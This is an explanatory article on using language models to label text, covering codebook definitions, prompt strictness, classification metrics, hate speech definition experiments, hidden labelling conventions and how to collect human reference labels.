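# Language models as text annotators: definitions, prompt strictness and agreement with human labellers

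## What it means to have a language model label text

Text annotation, or labelling, means assigning each text in a collection to a category according to a rule. The text may be a tweet, a news report, a sentence from a party manifesto or an answer to an open survey question. The categories usually form a short fixed list, such as "hateful" and "not hateful". A codebook gives labellers written instructions, including the name and definition of each category, rules for borderline cases and examples. Once the texts are labelled, researchers can count the labels, compare them across years or use them in a regression.

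Political scientists labelled text by hand to measure things that exist only in language, such as a party's position on welfare. Social media companies did it to find posts that broke their rules, and engineers did it to get examples for training and testing classifiers. Research assistants supplied careful labels at a high price. Crowd workers, paid a small fee per item on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, supplied cheaper labels, which *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) describes as generally noisier. Even with good labellers, hand labelling on a large scale is often costly, slow and inconsistent, according to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026). Older automatic methods only partly removed the need for it. Keyword counts miss much of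 what a reader would notice, and supervised classifiers learn from examples that somebody has to label first.

A codebook is necessary because people use the same ordinary word to cover different things. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, compare two projects that record protests. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which tracks demonstrations in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue. The CAMEO scheme for coding political events excludes them from its protest class. A rally for a candidate therefore counts as a protest in only one of the datasets, and both are correct under their own definitions.

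Halterman and Keith divide each codebook entry into a label, a short definition, clarifications of what does and does not belong, and examples of both. One of their codebooks, on political violence in Pakistan, defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a crowd that turns violent. A clarification adds a rule that few readers would guess from the word "riot" alone, which is that neither group can be a state force. A clash between students and police therefore normally falls under "violent political demonstration".

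### From codebook to prompt

A large language model is a program that estimates which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in a text. Fang and colleagues explain it as a very large relative of logistic regression. The model turns the input into a list of numbers h, holds a learned list of weights w for every token in its vocabulary, and computes

P(next token = tᵢ | input) = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h).

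If the input ends with a request to answer "hateful" or "not hateful", the most probable continuation is normally one of those two labels, so the model works as a classifier.

A language model follows instructions for labelling text reliably only after instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei and Bosma (2021) tuned a model of 137 billion parameters on more than 60 datasets, then tested it on types of task left out of the tuning. The tuned model beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given examples. Today's chat models have all had this kind of training.

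Zero-shot prompting means asking a model to label a text from instructions alone, without labelled examples. Few-shot prompting includes a few labelled examples in the prompt. Researchers differ slightly on whether a zero-shot prompt can include examples that belong to a definition or codebook. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, kept examples out of their definitions to preserve the zero-shot condition, while Halterman and Keith keep the codebook's own examples and still call the prompt zero-shot.

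A typical prompt contains a role, a definition, the text and the permitted answers. Here is an invented one:

> You are an experienced content moderator.
>
> Hate speech is language that attacks or demeans people because of their race, religion, ethnic origin, sex, sexual orientation or disability.
>
> Comment: "Harbour Party voters are vermin. Keep them out of this town."
>
> Is this comment hate speech under the definition above? Answer with one label only: HATEFUL or NOT_HATEFUL.

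Prompts range from a single question to a whole manual. The longest codebook that Halterman and Keith put into a prompt, for labelling sentences from party manifestos, has 142 categories and about 3,900 words. Nakamura and colleagues use a template with seven parts: a role, the topic, a description of the study and its data, the category definition, classification rules, the wording of the labels, and instructions to reason step by step. A short program then extracts the label from the output, because models often add an explanation that nobody requested. Halterman and Keith take the first valid label and ignore the rest.

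AI developers use the same method when one model judges another's outputs, with the model's response as the text and a grading rubric as the codebook. A judge model can misapply its rubric, just as a labelling model can misapply a definition of hate speech. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how chat models respond when users disagree with them. A Llama model labelled all the responses, and as a check, a human expert labelled a sample of 320 using the same codebook.

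### Subjective tasks, broad definitions and strict prompts

Some labelling tasks have answers that almost everyone accepts. Others are subjective, which *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) defines as having "diverse valid beliefs about what the correct data labels should be". The paper's main example is hate speech. In a small experiment, three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. People asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful agreed with one another 74% of the time on average, compared with 94% for those given detailed guidelines. A short definition without further guidelines did not improve agreement, which was 72.5% in that group.

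The comment about Harbour Party voters shows how a definition can decide a case. Under the definition in the prompt it is not hate speech, because the list of protected characteristics does not include party allegiance. It would be hate speech if the definition were "language that insults or demeans any person or group". A researcher who counts hateful comments will get a higher total with this broader definition, and the two totals measure different things. Platforms also have to choose a definition. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of "you are awful at this", which a game company might well treat as toxic although it attacks no protected group and so would not be hate speech.

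Definition breadth is how wide a range of cases a definition includes in a category. Prompt strictness is how much the whole prompt requires of a text before the model applies the label. A narrower definition makes a prompt stricter, but two other kinds of instruction can also make it stricter without changing the definition.

A prompt can include a rule for doubtful cases. Without context, the comment "You know what those people are like" may or may not refer to an ethnic group. A model that follows the rule "when in doubt, answer NOT_HATEFUL" will label this comment NOT_HATEFUL. Changing the rule to "when in doubt, answer HATEFUL" will reverse the label, even though the definition stays the same. The guide by Fang and colleagues includes a similar rule. Their example prompt is for scoring how specific a student's study goal is, from 0 to 2, and instructs the model to score an ambiguous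 or unclear goal "on the lower end".

The other is an evidence rule, which states what the text itself must contain. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that models tend to follow explicit cues in a document, but when the document has no evidence, they use information from their training, for example about a person with a recognisable name. It recommends that prompts define accuracy as fidelity to the text and allow the answer "cannot determine". Such a rule makes models less likely to base a label on outside knowledge.

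A strict prompt can therefore contain a broad definition, and a lenient prompt can contain a narrow one. If a researcher rewrites the definition and adds a rule for doubtful cases in the same revision, they cannot tell which of the two caused a change in the labels.

### Scoring a yes/no label

To find out how well a model labels, a researcher compares its answers with reference labels, usually a majority vote among people or an expert's decision. The category of interest, here "hateful", is the positive class. Every text then falls into one of four cells. In this invented example, a model has labelled 1,000 comments:

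| | Reference label: hateful | Reference label: not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: hateful** | 80 true positives (TP) | 60 false positives (FP) |
| **Model: not hateful** | 20 false negatives (FN) | 840 true negatives (TN) |

"True" and "false" mean only that the model matches or misses the reference label. As Nakamura and colleagues point out, a mismatch may mean that the model is wrong, that the human label is wrong, or that the text and the rule allow more than one defensible reading. The usual measures all come from these four counts:

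| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of texts in the positive class | (TP + FN) / all texts | 0.10 |
| Accuracy: share of texts on which model and reference agree | (TP + TN) / all texts | 0.92 |
| Precision: share of the model's positive labels that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.57 |
| Recall: share of the positive texts that the model finds | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 |
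| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.67 |
| Macro-F1: plain average of the F1 of each class | (F1 hateful + F1 not hateful) / 2 | 0.81 |
| Weighted F1: average of the same scores, weighted by class size | 0.10 × F1 hateful + 0.90 × F1 not hateful | 0.93 |

The last three rows describe the same labels but range from 0.67 to 0.93, so an F1 score means little unless one knows which kind it is. The large "not hateful" class, on which the model does well (F1 of 0.95), dominates the weighted average. A model that answered "not hateful" every time would still reach an accuracy of 0.90 and a weighted F1 of 0.85, but its macro-F1 would be 0.47 and its recall for hateful comments would be zero. Melis and colleagues report macro-F1, while *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses weighted F1 in its main results, so the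 two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

Published results show the same gap between accuracy and F1. In *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023) had GPT-4 repeat 27 labelling tasks from social science articles. Median accuracy was 0.85, but median F1 was 0.71. In nine tasks, precision or recall fell below 0.5, so the model missed more than half of the positive texts, or more than half of its positive labels were wrong, or both.

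Precision also depends on the base rate. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the share of negative texts that the model wrongly labels positive. Then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

The model in the example has r = 0.80 and f = 60/900, or about 0.067. Base rates vary widely in practice. Among the five main datasets in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), by Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, they range from 5.8% for hate speech on Twitter to 42.5% for toxic messages in game chat. With r and f unchanged, the example model would have a precision of about 0.42 at the lower rate and 0.90 at the higher one. Test sets can differ even more from ordinary traffic. Melis and colleagues drew samples in which 68% of the texts were hate speech, to match a purpose-built test suite, and the example model would have a precision of 0.96 on those samples. Precision on such a set is a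 poor guide to how many false alarms a moderator would see on a platform where hate speech is rare.

### From early enthusiasm to tests of the definition

Interest rose quickly in 2023, after Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli found in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* that the model was more accurate than crowd workers on most of their tasks. By June of that year, Pangakis and colleagues were arguing that researchers must always check a model against human labels for each task, and *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) repeated the advice. Halterman and Keith warned in 2024 that a model might ignore the codebook and apply the idea of "protest" it had learned in training. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined how the choice of model and settings can alter a study's conclusions. The same year, Melis and colleagues found that changing the definition of hate speech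 affected performance, though not in the same way for every model. Experiments in 2026 produced results that seem to conflict. Casanova and colleagues found that models labelled more texts positive under broader definitions and fewer under narrower ones, which suggests that models do respond to the wording. Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agree with attentive human coders about as often as the coders agree with one another. But when Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions in three political codebooks, so that each label carried another label's definition, the open models they tested rarely followed the new pairing. The studies used different models, which may explain part of the contrast, but they also addressed different questions. Where a definition matches the ordinary meaning of its label, a model can agree with people without using the definition.

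## Writing a definition that settles the borderline cases

Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, sort codebook definitions into three types by how specific they are. The least specific is the label alone, as in the prompt "Is this a protest?", which leaves the meaning to whatever the model learned in training. A dictionary definition is more specific, but it is written to suit many uses. WordNet, a lexical database of English, defines a protest as "a public (often organized) manifestation of dissent". The most specific type is a stipulative definition, which an expert writes for one purpose and which may depart from ordinary usage. ACLED, a widely used hand-coded dataset on political violence and protest, defines a protest as an "in-person public demonstration of three or more participants" who do not themselves engage in violence, though others may use violence against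 them.

The clauses a stipulative definition needs depend on the purpose of the study. Halterman and Keith imagine a political scientist who suspects that large, peaceful protests make opposition look less risky and so reduce votes for the government. That study's definition of protest has to exclude violent events, because violence may increase votes for the government.

Before language models, human labellers forced researchers to settle such points. A research assistant labelling a pilot batch would ask whether a strike counts as a protest or how many people make one, and the researcher would add the answer to the codebook. A language model returns a plausible label for every text without asking for clarification, which Halterman and Keith call "silent failure". They argue that this tempts researchers to skip the definition altogether. Their evidence is a handful of published studies,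 not a systematic count, but it includes their own 2021 study, in which they did not define "intervene" when they asked a model whether police had failed to intervene in communal violence. Another study tested models on 25 social science benchmarks and mostly left the class definitions out of the prompts.

Halterman and Keith separate conceptualisation errors, which come from an incomplete definition, from operationalisation errors, which come from applying a definition wrongly. A more capable model makes fewer operationalisation errors, but it cannot make up for an incomplete definition. If the codebook's definition of a protest never mentions violence, even a labeller that applies it perfectly will count riots as protests, and so will the human experts whose labels serve as the reference. The model and the experts may then agree closely on labels that do not fit the study.

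No codebook covers every case, so a researcher needs a way to tell when to stop adding to it. Halterman and Keith propose two standards. First, the codebook should address every aspect that experts in the field consider relevant to membership of the category and that might affect the results. Second, two experts working separately with only the codebook should agree almost perfectly. Both standards assume that a complete codebook fixes one right label for each text, so Halterman and Keith set subjective tasks aside. Still, people who disagree about what is hateful can often agree on what a written rule covers, as the participants with detailed guidelines did in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

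### Tightening a definition clause by clause

Suppose a researcher wants to find protests in local news and starts from the WordNet entry. Here are eight invented sentences from the news:

1. Two hundred residents marched to the town hall against the closure of the hospital.
2. More than 4,000 people signed an online petition against the closure.
3. A retired nurse stood alone outside the town hall with a placard against the closure.
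4. Dock workers stayed at home on Tuesday in a strike over pay.
5. A crowd angry about the closure smashed the windows of the mayor's office.
6. Police fired tear gas at residents who were sitting peacefully in the road against the closure.
7. Unions have called a march against the closure for next Saturday.
8. Residents demonstrated outside the hospital against the closure.

A lenient reader could accept all eight as public manifestations of dissent. If the researcher wants to find gatherings, the first fix is to change the label to "protest event", because "protest" can also mean a written objection. The label matters because the open models that Mishra and colleagues tested rarely followed a definition that clashed with its label.

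The definition next lists the necessary conditions, which every positive text must meet. A reader should be able to check each one in the text. "The event is a genuine protest" fails this test because the reader still has to decide what "genuine" means. The first three clauses in the table follow ACLED, and the last two are additions for this example.

| Clause added | Sentences removed | Sentences left |
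|---|---|---|
| Starting definition: a public manifestation of dissent | none | 1–8 |
| People gather in person in a public place | 2, 4 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| At least three people take part | 3 | 1, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| The participants use no violence; violence against them does not matter | 5 | 1, 6, 7, 8 |
| The text reports the event as having happened | 7 | 1, 6, 8 |
| A plural such as "residents" counts as three or more, and participants count as peaceful unless the text reports violence by them | none | 1, 6, 8 |

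Inclusions and exclusions apply the conditions to cases that a reader might still get wrong. The condition about gathering in person already rules out the dock workers, but many people think of a strike as a form of protest, so it is safer to exclude strikes by name. ACLED's codebook excludes them unless a demonstration accompanies them. Similarly, the wording about violence against participants makes clear that sentence 6 counts, though a hasty reader might reject it at the words "tear gas".

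The planned march in sentence 7 is a different kind of borderline case, because the general idea of protest doesn't settle whether an announcement counts. A study of how often street protests took place should leave it out, while a study of how unions mobilise might include it, so the researcher has to choose and write the choice down.

The last clause affects the result more than any other, even though it excludes none of the sentences. Sentence 1 gives a number but does not mention whether the marchers were peaceful. Sentence 6 describes peaceful residents but gives no number, and sentence 8 gives neither fact. If the researcher required the text to confirm both conditions, none of the eight sentences would qualify. If the prompt doesn't cover missing facts, the model has to guess, and it may guess differently from one text to the next. News reports often omit such facts, so the definition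 needs a rule for whether to presume the fact, presume its absence, or put the text in a separate "cannot determine" category.

The eight sentences are worth keeping because each clause now has at least one text that it should exclude or keep, and the researcher can run them through the model after every revision. Two colleagues can also label a fresh batch using only the written definition, and any disagreement points to a missing or unclear clause. However, Halterman and Keith warn that models can struggle with long prompts, so a more complete codebook may also be harder for a model to apply.

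### What the clauses of a hate speech definition did

Melis and colleagues similarly broke hate speech definitions into parts and measured how those parts affected a model's labels. They collected 20 definitions: 13 from research papers, three from the policies of Twitter/X, Facebook and YouTube, two from official documents of the United Nations and the European Union, and two written by ChatGPT and Gemini. In these they identified 14 conceptual elements, or separate pieces of content that a definition may or may not include.

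Four elements form the base of a hate speech definition: a form of communication, a target, some hostile content, and a link between the hostility and a characteristic that the target's group shares. An insult without that link is offensive language, not hate speech. Four more elements add detail to the base, for example by listing characteristics such as race, religion and disability. The remaining six add new information: consequences for society, consequences for individuals, exceptions, implicit hate, examples and references to law. By the paper's tally, only one of the 20 definitions, Facebook's, states an exception, so readers of the other 19 have to work out for themselves what the category excludes.

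The paper also advises against using "protected groups" as the defining condition. Which groups are protected varies with law and culture, so a labeller would need a second definition before applying the first. Melis and colleagues instead refer to hostility motivated by characteristics "attributed to that group and shared among its members", and treat the list of characteristics as optional.

They then assembled definitions from these parts, keeping the wording of each part fixed, and put them into prompts for Llama-3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and the smaller Flan-T5-XL. The texts came from three datasets. HateCheck is a synthetic test suite with 29 kinds of test case, *Learning from the Worst* contains difficult examples that people and a model produced together, and *Measuring Hate Speech* contains real social media posts. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to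 100. "Base" is the definition with the four basic elements, and "best crafted" is the highest score among 16 assembled definitions of hate speech, including the base.

| Dataset | Model | No definition | Dataset's own | Base | Best crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Llama-3 | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| | Mistral | 78.6 | 75.1 | 78.2 | 81.7 |
| | Flan-T5 | 72.2 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 76.3 |
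| *Learning from the Worst* | Llama-3 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| | Mistral | 56.1 | 53.8 | 55.8 | 62.2 |
| | Flan-T5 | 61.0 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 64.2 |
| *Measuring Hate Speech* | Llama-3 | 75.9 | 74.2 | 70.7 | 74.7 |
| | Mistral | 79.1 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 78.2 |
| | Flan-T5 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

The dataset's own definition beat the prompt with no definition in only four of the nine rows, even though it describes the labels against which the model is scored. The best crafted definition did so in six, but that count favours the crafted definitions, because the best of the 16 was chosen on the same texts that produced its score. Some of the gaps are also small compared with how much the models' answers vary between runs. Flan-T5 gave the same answer in all three runs of a prompt on only 58% to 78% of texts, depending on the dataset and definition. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama-3's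 training data included HateCheck, which may explain the model's high score on that test suite without a definition.

Longer definitions were not reliably better either. In the first round of definitions on HateCheck, the correlation between a definition's length and the score was 0.62 for Flan-T5 and −0.96 for Mistral.

The errors are more informative than the averages. Llama-3 mostly erred by calling harmless texts hateful. Adding a definition tended to increase these false alarms, though it also reduced the amount of hate speech the model missed. Mistral, by contrast, often missed hate speech, and a definition reduced its false alarms. Flan-T5 was more balanced but also tended to miss hate speech, especially in *Learning from the Worst*. A definition that worked well with one of these models could therefore have made another model's main fault worse.

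All three models did badly on counter-speech, in which a writer quotes a hateful statement to condemn it. Averaged over the prompts, Llama-3 labelled 93.75% of such texts as hateful, Flan-T5 84.81% and Mistral 76.63%. None of the definitions contained a rule about quotation. A human reader would hardly need one, since someone who condemns a slur shows no hostility to its target, but the models seem to have reacted to the hateful words themselves. A definition written for a model may therefore have to cover cases that seem obvious to its author.

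Stating a rule for a type of case did help with that type. HateCheck includes texts that resemble hate speech but are not, such as counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and abuse aimed at an individual for reasons unrelated to any group. Mistral mislabelled 34.81% of these texts when it had no definition, and 23.26% when it had one that listed the characteristics of hate speech and excluded attacks on a person's personality, ideas or opinions. But the definition also made Mistral less likely to label text as hate speech in general. It missed 27.14% of implicit hate speech, up from 18.75%, and 29.23% of hate speech in disguised spelling, up from 20.81%. Its overall macro-F1 on HateCheck fell from 78.6 to about 76.

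Mistral did better with a sentence stating that hate speech can be implicit, through irony, stereotypes or misinformation. With that sentence and the list of characteristics, it missed 15.71% of implicit hate speech and mislabelled 28.36% of the misleading texts, both lower rates than with no definition. The same sentence raised Llama-3's error rate on misleading texts from 60.00% to 67.18%. The exception lowered it to 53.92%, but Llama-3 had its lowest error rate on these texts, 47.59%, with no definition.

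These models were released between 2022 and 2024 and are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. The results are good evidence that a single clause can shift errors in one direction and have side effects elsewhere, but they don't reliably show how large the shifts would be in a current model. The analysis by type of text also rests on one synthetic dataset.

### Conventions that exist only in the labels

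A model can follow a definition and still score badly if the people who made the reference labels followed unpublished rules. RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for classifying scanned documents, is an extreme case because its creators never defined any of its 16 categories, such as letter, memo, budget and invoice. It holds 400,000 pages from the files of American tobacco companies. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had to reconstruct the rules from the labels. They read 1,000 pages from each category, drafted criteria, and revised them while seven annotators spent about two years checking the whole collection.

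Some of the conventions Larson and Leach found are hard to guess from the category names. "Resume" includes a few business cards, and "advertisement" includes scripts for radio and television spots. A handwritten letter belongs under "handwritten", not "letter". Scanned cheques made up 8.8% of the budget pages reviewed and 3.8% of the invoice pages, so they assigned cheques to "budget". A rule like this makes the labels consistent, but it is based on where the original labellers usually put cheques, which gives other projects no reason to do the same.

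About 10.5% of the labels are wrong by the reconstructed criteria. The error rate is 1.5% for resumes and 31.3% for letters, and 83.9% of the relabelled letters became memos. Larson and Leach accept that another team would draw some boundaries differently, especially the one between letters and memos. The error rate therefore depends partly on where a team draws the boundaries, but this concession also confirms that the original labels followed no agreed rule for separating letters from memos.

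Models trained on the benchmark learned its labelling patterns. LayoutLMv3, one of the strongest of these models, still predicted the old label on 75.8% of the 1,166 test pages whose label the audit changed. Zero-shot models cannot learn these patterns because they are not trained on the benchmark. The best zero-shot model in the audit, a commercial model called Jev that worked from the page images, matched 72.1% of the original test labels. It matched 78.5% after the auditors corrected the labels and removed the pages that fitted no single category, and 95.4% on about 1,000 newer documents that the auditors had collected and labelled under their own understanding of the categories. Clearer labelling cannot explain all of that difference, since the newer set covers only 12 of the 16 categories and its pages look different, but the original score of 72.1% understated how well the model could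 sort documents.

RVL-CDIP may be unusual because its documents come from a legal archive that wasn't intended for research. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested more ordinary datasets. They took 24 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and replaced each paper's method, usually a model trained on the paper's labels, with Jev and a zero-shot prompt. The prompts quoted the papers' label definitions, or gave only the label names if the original method had used only those. Jev came within half a point of the paper's method, or beat it, on 12 of 46 test sets. These included all eight test sets where the original method had not trained on the paper's labels, but only four of the 38 where it had.

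They assigned a main cause to each of the 34 shortfalls, and in 18 cases it was an annotation convention that the label name does not convey. For example, annotators of one hate speech dataset used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 test posts, while 150 had it in the reference labels. A language model drafted the causes and an author checked them, keeping the draft's choice in 27 of the 34 cases, so the count of 18 is a matter of judgement.

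Šuppa and Kopčan also tested more directly whether missing conventions cause errors, by adding sentences that state such conventions to the original prompts. Scores rose by 2.5 points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 4.4. On a dataset about the stance of tweets, two of the three sets of added sentences each raised scores by more than nine points, while on several other tasks the effect was close to zero. So unstated conventions do lower scores, and writing them down recovers part of the loss, but the average effect is smaller than the count of 18 in 34 might suggest.

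A task's description did not show whether its label names would be enough. Some tasks with elaborate guidelines were easy for a plain prompt, and many without them were hard. A researcher who inherits a labelled dataset should therefore read a good number of the labelled texts, look for types of case that the annotators treated consistently but the codebook omits, and decide whether to adopt each convention. If a convention does not suit the new study, relabelling those texts is better than writing the convention into the prompt to raise the score.

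### Letting a program refine the definition

Software can do part of this work. A prompt optimiser tries many wordings on labelled examples and keeps those that score best. Šuppa and Kopčan built a search that gives a language model the best questions so far, with some of the examples they get most wrong, and has it propose 20 new variants. The program tests each variant on 400 labelled texts and repeats the process for four rounds. It also fits a small statistical model that converts Jev's answers into the dataset's labels. A typical search cost $1.66 and closed 72% of the gap between the plain prompt and the paper's own method. It needed between 876 and 1,500 human labels, so it saves writing time but not labelling. Of 24 sets of questions that the search selected, 16 stated a convention that the original prompt lacked.

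The search rewards agreement with the reference labels, so it can favour a prompt that departs from the annotators' definition. One of the tasks asks which of two events in a news story came first. The guidelines tell annotators to answer "vague" unless they are 80% confident of what the writer meant, and the original prompt included this rule. The optimised question dropped it and described "vague" as the case where the text does not give the order. The score rose from 54.4 to 62.4, partly because of the statistical step that followed. That is an improvement for someone who only wants to reproduce the labels, but someone who has to explain in a publication what "vague" meant would now have a different definition from the one the annotators used.

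Language models can also suggest edge cases earlier, while a researcher is still drafting the codebook. Halterman and Keith see this as a way to save time, but note that nobody yet knows whether it makes researchers overconfident that their codebook is complete. Experts would have to label texts under several versions of the codebook to find out whether a suggested revision is better.

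## Collecting the human labels for comparison

To check a model's labels, a researcher needs people to label some of the same texts. Their labels and their level of agreement with one another form the human baseline. Choosing different labellers, sampling different texts or rewording the question can change this baseline and so raise or lower the model's score.

### Descriptive and prescriptive labels

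Before recruiting labellers, the researcher has to decide whether they should give their own opinions or apply a rule. Röttger and colleagues call these approaches descriptive and prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation works like a survey. Labellers answer questions such as "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", and the spread of answers is part of the result. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies the view in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. This suits content moderation, where a company has to enforce its own policy.

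In prescriptive annotation, disagreement between labellers shows that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were unclear, and the researcher can fix either. In descriptive annotation, it may reflect a real difference of opinion or a careless click. The researcher cannot tell which from the labels alone, so low agreement in this case is not evidence of poor work.

The hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues showed that a short definition is not enough to make labels prescriptive. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several people beyond chance, was 0.15 with a short definition, 0.20 for personal views and 0.78 with detailed guidelines. People given a short definition also tended to disagree about the same posts as people asked for personal views, which suggests that they too relied on their own opinions. Many datasets with a one-sentence definition may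 therefore be closer to opinion surveys than their creators intended.

Descriptive labels are not a fair test of a model that has to apply a strict definition. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments attack people for a protected characteristic, and the prompt defines hate speech in that way. Labellers who give their personal view call those 100 comments hateful, along with another 100 that insult a party's voters or are cruel to one person. Against these labels, a model that applied the definition perfectly would have a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67, while a model that ignored the definition and marked every nasty comment could score close to 1. The comparison measures how far the definition departs from popular opinion, which may be worth knowing, but it cannot show whether the model followed its instructions.

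To compare human labels with a model's, the human labellers need the same definition as the model and enough guidance to apply it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that they also record which guideline they used for each text. If a person and a model then disagree, the researcher can look up the guideline the person used.

### Experts, trained coders and crowd workers

Crowd workers are easy to recruit in large numbers, but some barely read the texts. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 98,000 posts from X that mentioned the 2024 US election and had six language models label them. To check the models, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. At first, workers often answered all true or all false, and any model would have scored badly against such careless labels. These answers stopped after the researchers limited the job to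 workers with more than 1,000 approved tasks, an approval rate above 95% and the site's "Master" status. In a comparison reported in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, crowd workers agreed with trained coders less closely than language models did.

Training helps, but a short course may not be enough for a difficult task. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics undergraduates label sentences from TED talks by whether they expressed feelings, judged people's behaviour or evaluated things. The students, none of them native English speakers, practised for a semester but did not reach high agreement. The models matched a senior linguist best. However, she alone labelled the 440 gold-standard sentences, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have disagreed with her.

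Experts can disagree a lot. In a study by Rashid and Shaban-Nejad (2026), *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions*, two experts gave the same sentiment label to only 59% of Reddit posts before they settled on a consensus. Their Cohen's kappa, the version of kappa for two labellers, was 0.344. The model Gemini-3-Flash differed from the consensus on 52 of 150 test posts, and the experts had initially disagreed on 29 of these. If only one expert had labelled the posts, all 52 differences would have looked like model errors.

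Sometimes the best labellers are people who resemble the writer. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found that people who shared a writer's demographics identified the writer's emotions better than people who did not. For descriptive labels, the researcher must first decide whose views to collect. Röttger and colleagues mention a project on harassment of women journalists that recruited women journalists as labellers.

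### What labellers' backgrounds change

Röttger and colleagues review earlier research which found that non-Black labellers were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Wang and colleagues looked for similar patterns among their 34 workers, who labelled 1,000 randomly chosen posts for conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire. Three workers labelled each post.

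Political ideology was related to all five labels, but the associations were mostly small. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1, was 0.27 for speculation, 0.17 for hate speech and 0.06 for conspiracy. Workers further to the right were somewhat more likely to label a post as hate speech and slightly less likely to label it as speculation.

The very small p-values make these results look stronger than they are. The tests counted about 3,000 labelling assignments, but these came from only 34 people. Three were Republicans, and six called themselves conservative or very conservative. One or two unusual workers could produce a difference between such small groups. The definitions also left room for political judgement. For example, the definition of speculation covered unverified claims circulated "for political advantage", so workers had to guess the writer's motives.

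A researcher should recruit labellers from more than one background and record those backgrounds. Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse group even for prescriptive work, because every set of guidelines has gaps that labellers fill with their own judgement.

### How many people per text

A majority vote reduces random mistakes. If each labeller independently gets 20% of texts wrong, a majority vote of three labellers is wrong on 10.4% of them and a vote of five on 5.8%. Voting does not correct a mistake that most labellers share, such as misreading an unclear rule in the same way.

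On subjective tasks, a majority vote also discards minority views. If five people label each comment, a three-to-two vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. A model that agrees with the two dissenters is then penalised as much as a model that contradicts all five labellers. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test of whether a model can replace a human labeller, simulated labellers from a larger and a smaller group with different views. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed the test when the larger group dominated the pool.

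The alternative is to keep the distribution of labels, for example "60% hateful", and compare the model's answers with it. This preserves disagreement, but it doesn't give a moderator a decision to enforce, and it mixes real differences of opinion with careless labelling. It also requires many more labellers. If a population is evenly split over a comment, a random group of five will divide five to none or four to one in 37.5% of cases. One toxicity dataset that Röttger and colleagues cite used 641 labellers for 15 texts. The share of labellers who call a text toxic also doesn't measure how severe it is, because everyone may agree that a mild insult is toxic.

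For a prescriptive task, a majority vote among three to five trained labellers is usually a reasonable compromise, with an expert to settle close cases. In either approach, the researcher should store every individual label, because individual labels can't be recovered from a majority.

Researchers also have to decide how to handle texts with no majority label. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), a study of how markets react to political pressure on the US central bank, dropped 10 of 250 articles because its three human raters chose three different labels. The models' majority vote matched the human majority on 78.8% of the remaining 240. The paper notes that dropping the contested articles inflates accuracy because the remaining ones are easier. Counting all ten as errors would lower accuracy only to about 76%, but the effect would be larger in a task with more disagreement.

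### Six raters and 100 tweets

In *Nobody Truly Agrees on Sentiment*, Weigle (2026) had six people label 100 tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and compared their labels with those from three language models (Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-4-Maverick) and three older tools. Of the older tools, TextBlob and VADER are simple, and VADER relies on fixed rules. The third, Twitter-roBERTa-base, is a neural network trained on tweets and is smaller than the language models.

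The human labellers reached only "fair" agreement with one another, a conventional name for kappas from 0.21 to 0.40. The language models reached "moderate" to "substantial" agreement (0.41 to 0.80) with the human labellers and substantial agreement with one another. Twitter-roBERTa-base matched the human ratings best, ahead of all three language models.

Jayanetti (2025), in *A Battle of Opinions*, gives exact kappas for what appear to be the same tweets and human ratings, though without the language models:

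| Comparison | Positive, negative or neutral | Negative or not | Positive or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people with one another (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Human majority with Twitter-roBERTa-base (Cohen's kappa) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
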